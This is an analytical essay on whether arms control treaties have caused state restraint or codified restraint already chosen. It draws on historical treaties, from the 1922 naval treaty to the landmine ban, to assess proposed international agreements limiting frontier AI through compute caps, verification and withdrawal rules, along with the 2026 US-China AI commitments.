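A government that wants a banned weapon can cheat or leave the treaty. Suppose the weapon is worth W to it, cheating would do it harm V (allowing for the chance of getting caught), and leaving would do it harm L. The government will comply as long as W is lower than both V and L. Once W exceeds either, it has a reason to choose the less harmful option. Finland's departure shows that it valued mines at more than L and that L was lower than V, but not that L was high. Governments that leave openly are treating a breach as worse than an exit, but they may expect the exit to do them fairly little harm.

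V was very high for Finland and Poland. Under their laws, neither could have hidden the purchase of a million mines from its parliament and press. Both also want Russia to know about the mines, because mines deter an enemy only if it knows about them.

Russia could violate the INF Treaty with fairly little risk because the 9M729 was mobile and looked much like a legal missile. Withdrawing would have freed the United States to deploy missiles in Europe, and Moscow would have taken the blame. Russian officials talked about withdrawing in the mid-2000s, but Russia stayed in the treaty. In 2023 Russia suspended New START rather than withdrawing, which it could have done on three months' notice. The suspension got rid of the inspectors and gave the United States a reason to stay under the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

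The strongest sign that the law itself mattered is that governments waited for treaty limits to expire. Britain delayed two battleships until New Year's Day, and Congress set its submarine funding to start after New START expired. A government that saw treaties only as descriptions of its own plans would have had no reason to wait. But none of them waited long, and preparations that the treaties allowed were already under way.

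Negotiators can make a treaty harder to leave. Under the landmine ban, a member at war cannot withdraw until the war ends. Ukraine, which joined in 2006, therefore cannot leave while it fights an enemy that uses mines on a huge scale. The United States began sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines in late 2024, and in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine's obligations continue. The withdrawal clause made leaving the treaty harder for Ukraine than violating it, and the result was something close to open breach.

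Making a treaty hard to leave can also deter states from joining. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that withdrawal clauses work like insurance, and that governments will accept deeper commitments if they know they can get out. Finland hesitated for more than a decade before it gave up its mines, and it might have kept them if the treaty had offered no way to leave.

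## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, scored 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They call an attempt successful if states held back afterwards. By that standard, the ban on weapons on the moon counts as much of a success as the limits on American and Soviet missile launchers, although no state was about to put weapons on the moon. The table below applies the four tests separately to ten treaties and shows how the parties checked on one another. A question mark means the evidence is missing or disputed.

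| Treaty | Had the leading states already decided? | Depth | Reluctant states and holdouts | After a breach or an exit | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty (1922) | Partly | Deep | Japan resented its quota but began no battleships | Britain began two battleships the day after the limits ended | Spies and the press |
| Partial test ban (1963) | No, they had only paused | Deep for atmospheric tests, shallow for weapons development | France and China tested in the air until 1974 and 1980 | No exits; suspected test in 1979 (?) | Each side's own sensors |
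| NPT (1968) | Yes, the five nuclear powers kept their weapons | Shallow for most members, deep for some (?) | South Korea joined under pressure and gave up its program; India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs | North Korea left and tested; its neighbors stayed in | Inspectors |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Largely in Washington; Moscow unclear (?) | Shallow in 1972, deep for Washington by the late 1990s | No other parties | Moscow built a banned radar; Washington left in 2002 and deployed defenses | Satellites |
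| Biological weapons (1972) | Yes in Washington, no in Moscow | Shallow for Washington, deep for Moscow | France gave the weapons up 12 years before joining; Israel unclear (?) | Moscow cheated; Washington did not rebuild | None |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unclear in Moscow (?) | Deep | China never joined and built many such missiles | Russia cheated; Washington tested a missile 16 days after the end | Inspectors until 2001 |
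| Chemical weapons (1993) | Yes, for most of their stocks | Deep for the remainder and for India | India disclosed its stock; Egypt and Israel unclear (?) | Syria went on using gas; Russia denies using tear gas (?) | Inspectors |
| Comprehensive test ban (1996, not in force) | Yes, in four of five nuclear powers | Shallow for Washington and Moscow; China disputed (?) | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested, then stopped | No open test by a signatory; alleged secret Chinese test (?) | Sensors |
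| Landmine ban (1997) | The largest powers never joined | Deep for Finland, shallow for Poland | Finland joined late and destroyed a million mines | Five members left; at least three plan to make or buy mines | Members' own reports |
| New START (2010) | Unclear (?) | Moderate on paper | China stayed outside and is expanding its force | No confirmed growth past the limits (?) | Inspectors until 2020 |

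Many of the question marks concern Moscow and Beijing, which publish far fewer of their internal papers than Washington does. This difference also affects what the table shows about who decided first, and may partly explain why codification looks like an American habit. Historians can read the minutes showing that American officials had lost interest in biological weapons, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether a Soviet committee came to a similar view of missile defenses.

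### Leading states, followers and later governments

In half of the ten treaties, at least one leading state had largely decided what it would do before it signed, and the treaty required more of other states than of that one. The NPT is the extreme case. Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Bennett's *Evolution of Treaties* (2025), which draws on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts, reports that complaints about the nuclear powers breaking their side of the NPT bargain come up routinely in negotiations. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York* reports that the treaty's May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus.

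Treaties have not always restrained the states that followed a leader into them. The Soviet Union followed the United States into the biological weapons ban and then built the largest known program. Leading states have also given up programs that were still active. They had battleships under construction in 1922, were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere a year before the 1963 ban, and had new missiles deployed in 1987.

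In those three cases, each government's choice depended on its rival's. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did not depend on a rival's, so he could announce it on his own and leave the treaty for later. A treaty seems to restrain the leading states most when neither will stop alone. Its effect on other states seems greatest when one of the leading states has already stopped.

The effect of treaties on later governments is harder to judge. The ABM Treaty in the 1990s, the INF Treaty in the 2010s and the landmine ban after 2022 all held back a government that had come to want the weapon. All three governments eventually left, so the treaties only delayed the weapons. However, we know about these cases because the governments left, and one that considered withdrawing but stayed would be much harder to find.

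### Does a deep treaty need inspectors?

Inspectors watched the destruction of the chemical stockpiles and the intermediate-range missiles, two of the deepest reductions in the table. The worst known breach occurred under the one treaty with no verification system. Coe and Vaynman give a reason to expect deeper cuts to need more monitoring. Limiting a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance more when nobody is supposed to have any. The history of the INF Treaty also fits, since its inspections ended on schedule in 2001 and Washington dates Russia's first tests of the banned missile to the late 2000s.

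The Washington naval treaty is the strongest counterexample to the claim that restraint depends on inspection, since it kept five wary navies within most of its limits for 14 years without inspectors. Battleships were easy to count, though, so inspection may matter mainly for weapons that outsiders can't count. Finland is an exception even to that, since it destroyed a million easily hidden mines under a treaty that relies on members to report on themselves. Its parliament and press probably provided the scrutiny that inspectors would have.

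Inspected treaties may also have a good record partly because of when states signed them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 agreements reached between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 percent of which had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Inspected treaties thus cluster in the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow both wanted smaller arsenals and might have kept many of their promises without inspectors.

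Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, studied durability instead of depth, using a dataset of 43 negotiations and agreements. She concluded that modest agreements are quicker to reach, but that agreements with a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures, last longer. One of her main examples was the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, whose survival she credited to its intrusive confidence-building measures. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2007, and withdrew altogether in 2023.

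### Norms with and without law

The nuclear powers have not openly broken the comprehensive test ban, although it has never entered into force. The taboo on using nuclear weapons developed before any treaty banned their use. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on its success. Six of the arrangements they list had no legal force, including unspoken American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. They do not mark any of the six as a failure.

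This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an unspoken understanding that broke down would look like an ordinary arms race, and nobody would think to list it. The 1958–61 testing moratorium, which broke down completely, is not on the list.

The table shows few, if any, norms that outlived a binding treaty. After the naval, missile-defense and intermediate-range missile limits ended, at least one former party soon tested or built what they had prohibited. New START expired too recently to judge. Numerical limits may not create much of a norm, because a 36,000-ton battleship carries no particular stigma, while people can condemn poison gas or a nuclear test without counting anything. Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans usually do better than rules about how to use a weapon. They score the 1980 rules on landmines as unsuccessful and the 1997 ban as generally successful.

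That judgment dates from 2022, before five members left the landmine ban. Landmines are now the main counterexample to the idea that stigma protects a complete ban, although the great majority of members have stayed. Bennett found it hard to say whether treaties create norms or write down existing ones, and thought there were arguable examples of both.

### Were determined cheats stopped?

None of the ten treaties, on its own, is known to have stopped a government that was determined to cheat and willing to accept the consequences. It took a war to end Iraq's nuclear program and the threat of airstrikes to get most of Syria's chemicals out of the country. The Soviet biological weapons program continued until about the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

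The closest thing to a counterexample is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the ABM Treaty. Washington complained for years, and in 1989 Moscow agreed to dismantle it. But by then Gorbachev wanted good relations with the United States more than he wanted the radar, so the case doesn't show that a treaty can stop a government determined to cheat.

Even when states cheated, the need for secrecy kept most of their programs small or slow, though the Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons program. None of the cheating states is known to have built a nuclear weapon while under the NPT's safeguards.

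Breaches have also spread less than one might fear. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Syria's gas attacks did not lead to many others, and that few states sought nuclear weapons after North Korea left the NPT. Washington and Moscow negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute over the radar was still open. Egel and Vaynman see this as evidence that treaties can survive cheating. The same would happen if most members had never wanted the weapons, so it does little to show whether treaties cause restraint or codify it.

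### Two explanations that leave the treaty out

The idea that states give up only weapons of little military value fits some cases better than others. Bennett concludes that, outside the nuclear field, most weapons under treaty limits are obsolete compared with the alternatives. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) dismisses the idea that hostile governments would limit anything they consider critical to their goals. Low military value explains the American renunciation of biological weapons well, but it does not explain the 1922 limits on battleships, which were then the main measure of naval power, or the 1987 agreement by both superpowers to destroy missiles on which they had recently spent heavily. It is an incomplete explanation even for gas because, as Scharre and Lamberth note, the threat of gas alone makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, in which they see, breathe and shoot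 badly.

States may also give up a weapon if something else can do the same job. Navies built cruisers instead of battleships, weapons designers tested underground, and both superpowers kept their sea-launched missiles after 1987. Substitutes explain the 1963 ban better than anything else. They explain much less about Sweden and Switzerland, which explored building a bomb and then joined the NPT without a formal ally to protect them with nuclear weapons. They also don't explain the case of Finland, whose army now wants its mines back. Even where a substitute exists, most armed forces would rather have both weapons, so the treaty may still be the reason they have only one.

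### The negotiations that failed

All ten treaties in the table reached a signed text, and nine entered into force. Governments must have given up on many other proposals. Bennett planned a separate section on these, but the interviewees, who agreed that there must have been plenty, could not name them precisely enough to identify them. The best example was a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for bombs, which diplomats have discussed for decades without agreeing on a text. Bennett chose the ten treaties from 35 known ones, partly because states had complied with them and they had reduced harm. Choosing cases this way is sensible for learning how successful treaties come about, but it cannot show how often treaties succeed.

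Nelson included failures in her dataset. One was the talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1989 without producing an agreement. She blames a lack of interest among senior leaders and the absence of a threat that worried them. Gray's paradox would predict the opposite, since he thought agreement came easily when nobody needed it. Another was the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing whole categories of nuclear weapons but reached no agreement. They signed the INF Treaty 14 months later, so Reykjavik may not belong among the failures.

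In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe avoid the problem by starting from weapons instead of treaties. They cover 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since about 1760, including artillery, machine guns and torpedoes, and ask which ones states have limited. They leave out bayonets as too unimportant to need a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth include one bayonet, the German sawback of the First World War, and count its withdrawal as a success. Researchers can therefore make arms control look more or less successful by including or excluding minor weapons.

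Coe and Vaynman studied three rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, and most attempts at limits in those rivalries failed. Leaving out such failures makes arms control look easier than it is. It can also make treaties look less effective than they could be. If governments sign mostly the treaties that require them to give up little, signed treaties will show small effects, even if a stricter one would have had a large effect had governments agreed to it.

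Failed talks can also suggest what states would have done without a treaty. After the interwar powers limited warships but not armies or aircraft, spending on large warships fell while the powers kept competing in other arms. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the powers chose warships because they were easy to count, and not because they had stopped wanting them, this difference is some of the best evidence in these cases that a treaty caused restraint. The comparison is imperfect, because battleships were ruinously expensive and aircraft were improving so fast that governments had more reason to keep buying new ones.

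## What the answer implies for an international agreement on AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system its parties may build. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, and in 2026 governments began to discuss much weaker commitments. How much to expect from either depends partly on whether arms control treaties have caused restraint or codified it.

If treaties mostly codify restraint that governments have already chosen, people who want limits on AI should first try to change what governments want. Nixon gave up biological weapons because his officials saw little use for them, and the Biological Weapons Convention came later. On this reading, evidence that persuades leaders of the danger is more useful than a draft treaty, and any treaty they sign before they are persuaded will require little of them.

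If treaties cause restraint, delaying an AI agreement is a mistake. The ABM Treaty required the United States to give up little in 1972, but in the 1990s it obstructed an administration that wanted missile defenses. An early AI agreement might similarly constrain future governments. It might also bind countries that have not started to build advanced AI, before their companies and armed forces depend on the technology.

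The historical cases partly support both the view that treaties cause restraint and the view that they codify it, so it makes sense to work on leaders' beliefs and on a treaty text at the same time. Without an agreement, leaders who are worried about AI may each wait for the other to stop. An early agreement is most useful if it creates something that a later government would find hard to undo, such as an inspectorate or a register of AI chips.

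A shallow AI pact could also do harm by falsely reassuring the public. It might cover only what governments chose to declare, as early nuclear inspections in Iraq did. Defenders of small first steps can answer that Iraq's secret program led governments to strengthen an inspectorate that already existed. But they did so only after inspections had failed, and anyone who thinks a single failure with AI could be fatal has reason not to rely on learning that way.

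### A draft treaty to halt the most powerful AI

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt, possibly for decades, on building AI that is substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. They think developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw a 10 percent or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. They admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing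 some secrets and creating powers that governments could abuse.

The draft limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

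These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither was the most advanced model of its time. The treaty would have allowed people to keep using both models but prohibited anyone from training another on the same scale.

The penalties begin with sanctions and can end with cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centers, including those of states that never joined. A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters of chips. The other members could still attack it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence. Downs and colleagues would expect such a deep treaty to need severe punishments. But Helfer's point about exit clauses also applies, because states will be reluctant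 to join a treaty that is so hard to leave.

The inspection rules are weaker than the penalties. A challenge inspection requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Read literally, the draft lets either country block an inspection of its own data centers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single member a veto. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries run their own verification efforts and by protecting whistleblowers.

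Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. The early stages would require little of governments, so if the later ones never came, critics could say the early ones had given false assurance.

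### Why a fixed cap gets deeper

A cap on compute limits something that would otherwise grow very fast. Suppose that the largest training runs would use *g* times as much compute each year without a treaty, and that a treaty freezes them at their present size. After *n* years, the treaty has cut the compute in the largest runs by this share:

*cut = 1 − g^(−n)*

If *g* is 4, developers without a treaty would be using four times the cap after one year, so the cut is 75 percent. After two years they would be using 16 times the cap, and the cut is 94 percent. The figure of 4 is illustrative but plausible. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The growth rate may have changed since then, and it can't stay that high forever because the money for chips and electricity is limited.

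| Years after signing | Cap at present level, g = 4 | Cap at present level, g = 5 | Cap at a quarter of present level, g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 98% | 99% | more than 99% |

The last column roughly describes the position DeepSeek would have been in under the draft treaty in 2025, since DeepSeek had already used four times the proposed cap.

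A freeze at the present level would thus be shallow when signed and deep a year or two later. The ABM Treaty took about 25 years to go from shallow to deep. A freeze is attractive to anyone who thinks treaties cause restraint, because a government that would refuse a 94 percent cut might accept a freeze. However, governments can also foresee this change, and may bargain as hard over a limit that will constrain them in two years as over one that constrains them now. The temptation to cheat would also grow each year, so a penalty that was heavy enough at first might soon be too light.

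AI can keep improving under the cap. Better training methods have reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, after about 15 months, a developer limited to 10^24 operations could match a model that had needed four times as many. The percentages in the table would stay the same, because developers without a cap would have benefited from the better methods too. But if the danger depends on what an AI system can do, and not on how far it lags behind what developers would have built without a cap, a cap on compute alone only postpones the danger.

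This is why the draft also restricts research, which is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them essential. They suggest interviewing these researchers and tracking where they work. Even so, a few people with a new idea could seriously weaken the treaty. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

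### How an agreement would end

Most proposals to limit AI say little about when the limits should be lifted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties for guidance and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty entirely. Their rules on ending mostly cover a member that wants to leave early.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would draw up "relaxation conditions", which are tests that AI developers or governments must pass before the cap goes up. The tests would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

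Good conditions for lifting a cap on AI are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. A period without serious accidents seems more relevant, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause accidents on purpose, and a good record with restricted AI would not show that unrestricted AI was safe. A panel of experts may judge safety more accurately, but governments might resent handing them the decision.

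Companies can also prepare for any date on which the limits are due to end. An AI company could do this lawfully, as Britain did with its battleships in 1936, by building data centers to run existing models and switching them to training as soon as the cap ended. If *g* were 4 and the cap had lasted five years, developers without a cap would by then have been using about a thousand times as much compute as it permitted. Even a company that made up only part of that difference would be training a model far beyond any that had been tested.

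The two proposals also differ on how much notice a member must give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a large data center has taken. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members could then leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want twelve months so that the remaining members can make sure the departing state is harmless. The shorter period would make joining less risky but give the remaining members less time to react to a withdrawal.

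They are even further apart on enforcement. Finke assumes the more pessimistic case, in which members can't switch off one another's chips. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation would be most valuable if states with and without advanced AI still had much to gain from trading with each other, which Finke considers uncertain. Because the restraint a fixed cap requires grows quickly, reputation would probably be a much better safeguard in the first year of the agreement than in the fifth.

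How much enforcement the agreement needs depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Leaders who think superintelligence would kill everyone gain nothing by secretly building it, so an agreement among them would need almost no enforcement. A leader who expects it to bring permanent dominance has little reason to fear punishment, because the winner could ignore it. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, since they think everyone would lose the race. Their proposal includes military action partly to deter governments that disagree. This dependence on leaders' beliefs is the best argument for the codification reading's advice, because changing their minds would do more than any penalty clause. But even leaders who agreed about the danger would want proof that their rivals did too, and a treaty with inspections could supply it.

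### Whether governments could check

Vaynman and Volpe, who are among the strongest sceptics on verification, argue that how hard a technology is to police depends on two features. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. This depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widespread, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

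| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian use | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits possible if inspectors see little |
| Hard to tell military from civilian use | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

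Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect military AI to fall into a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too many secrets. Inspectors may be unable to tell a targeting program from a commercial one without examining its inner workings, which no government will want to show them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges", even if governments agree that control would benefit them. States might do better to limit how they use AI than what kinds they have, although others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

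This is a strong objection to a ban on military AI, but a weaker one to a cap on compute. The cap applies to every large training run, so inspectors need to know only where the chips are and whether anyone is using them for training, not whether the resulting model will guide missiles or answer customers' questions. That is easier to find out, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. However, the cap restricts civilian AI as well.

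The cap does not solve the problem of integration. The same data center may train models, store hospital records and work for an intelligence agency. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspections at sensitive military and intelligence sites, and acknowledge that this could look unfair. A government that meant to cheat would also know to do it at those sites.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Baker finds that the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons have had no known major failure, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, as in Iraq. States also accepted a good deal of exposure, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

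Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking AI training would be no harder than what states have already managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has done without revealing the user's data or software. Governments would need to set up a limited verification system that they could expand quickly once they had the will. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and Washington and Moscow admitted inspectors to intermediate-range missile sites before long-range ones.

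This supports starting with a modest agreement, provided that it creates something to build on, as a register of large data centers might but a promise to exchange views would not. Baker's argument applies only to training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, so it would weaken if better methods let developers use fewer. It also depends on governments tolerating burdens like those of nuclear inspections, and Baker noted in 2023 that they gave AI risks a fairly low priority.

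Wasil and colleagues expect the openness states will accept to depend on how much danger they see. They also recommend offering something in return, as the IAEA does when it helps its members with nuclear energy. States in an AI agreement could share safe applications of the technology. Their comparison includes the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Its members decide by consensus, and critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. Outdated lists would be a more serious problem for AI, because training methods could improve threefold within a year and leave a limit far too loose. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body revise the thresholds, but the Executive Council could veto its changes.

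### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments decided how many battleships and warheads to order. A treaty would bind companies only through national laws, so the laws and agencies that each member created would matter even more than they did for chemical weapons. Companies would also stand to make a lot of money if the cap were relaxed, and Finke expects them to try to satisfy the wording of any condition for relaxing it, whether or not the danger had passed. On the other hand, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would favor a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Their position resembles that of two rival states that would each stop if the other did, although a company risks little by saying it favors a slower pace when no agreement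 is likely soon.

Restraint costs more for AI than it did for most weapons because AI is commercially valuable. The Chemical Weapons Convention left nearly all of the chemical industry's products alone, whereas a compute cap would restrict what AI companies most want to sell. Scher and colleagues would still allow existing models and specialized systems for purposes such as medical research, but this would only reduce the loss. Because of that loss, if states kept to a strict cap, it would be hard to argue that the agreement had merely codified what they already wanted.

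Speed is another difference. The original members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ten years to destroy their stocks. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it would grow 16-fold during two years of talks, and a limit that was realistic at the start would be obsolete by the end. Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation, since a cheater with enough chips could finish a banned training run in months.

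No leading state has given up advanced AI before a treaty required it, the way the United States gave up biological weapons under Nixon. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Unlike Nixon, an American president who halted AI alone would give up a valuable lead.

The closest precedents for an AI agreement are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the INF Treaty of 1987, which rivals signed while their programs were still active. These treaties plausibly restrained the leading states, which is encouraging. But those governments had strong reasons, such as cost or fear, to want a deal, and the United States and China do not yet seem to feel the same pressure over AI.

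Trachtenberg and Dodge's warning about one-sided compliance also applies to AI. If China could hide large training runs better than American companies could, a cap would mainly restrain the American companies. Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject any plan that relies on states to report their own chips.

### What governments did in 2026

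When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American government used the term "super intelligence" in its statement, while the Chinese government used "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over the kind of system Scher and colleagues want to ban.

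President Trump said at the time that he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). The September agreement has no depth, since neither government promised to forgo anything. It resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which limited no weapons but could have been useful in an emergency.

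The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant, and that the United States had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Export controls hold back a rival without restraining the state that imposes them, so they are closer to competition than to arms control.

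On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording left the scope of the agreement unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

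On the timing test, the pledge looks like codification. The two countries had already reached an understanding in 2024 on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and neither is known to have changed a military program because of the pledge. Its depth is hard to measure because nobody has said what counts as human involvement, which could include a commander approving a list of 500 targets in a minute.

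The pledge fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to limit conduct instead of capabilities. It also has the weakness they describe. An outsider who examines a wrecked building cannot tell whether a person or a program chose to strike it, so the other side might not know that anyone had broken the pledge.

A larger group of states discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate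 a binding ban. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down" and said that delay put civilians at risk.

Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant. Most of the 98 probably have much less to give up, so their support is weak evidence that a ban would restrain anyone. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that Russian objections defeated the plan.

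Supporters could write a strict treaty without the reluctant powers, as campaigners did with landmines. Bower's research supports this approach, but large armies may find autonomous weapons harder to give up than landmines if their enemies' drones react faster than people can.

None of these commitments has yet faced a breach or an exit, so the last of the four tests can't be applied yet. It would be better evidence of restraint if an agreement led a government to cancel an autonomous weapon already in its budget, or a company to drop a planned training run. The promise to keep people involved is easy to honor while human commanders can keep up with the fighting. If machines become much faster, an army that still waits for a person to decide will give up an advantage.
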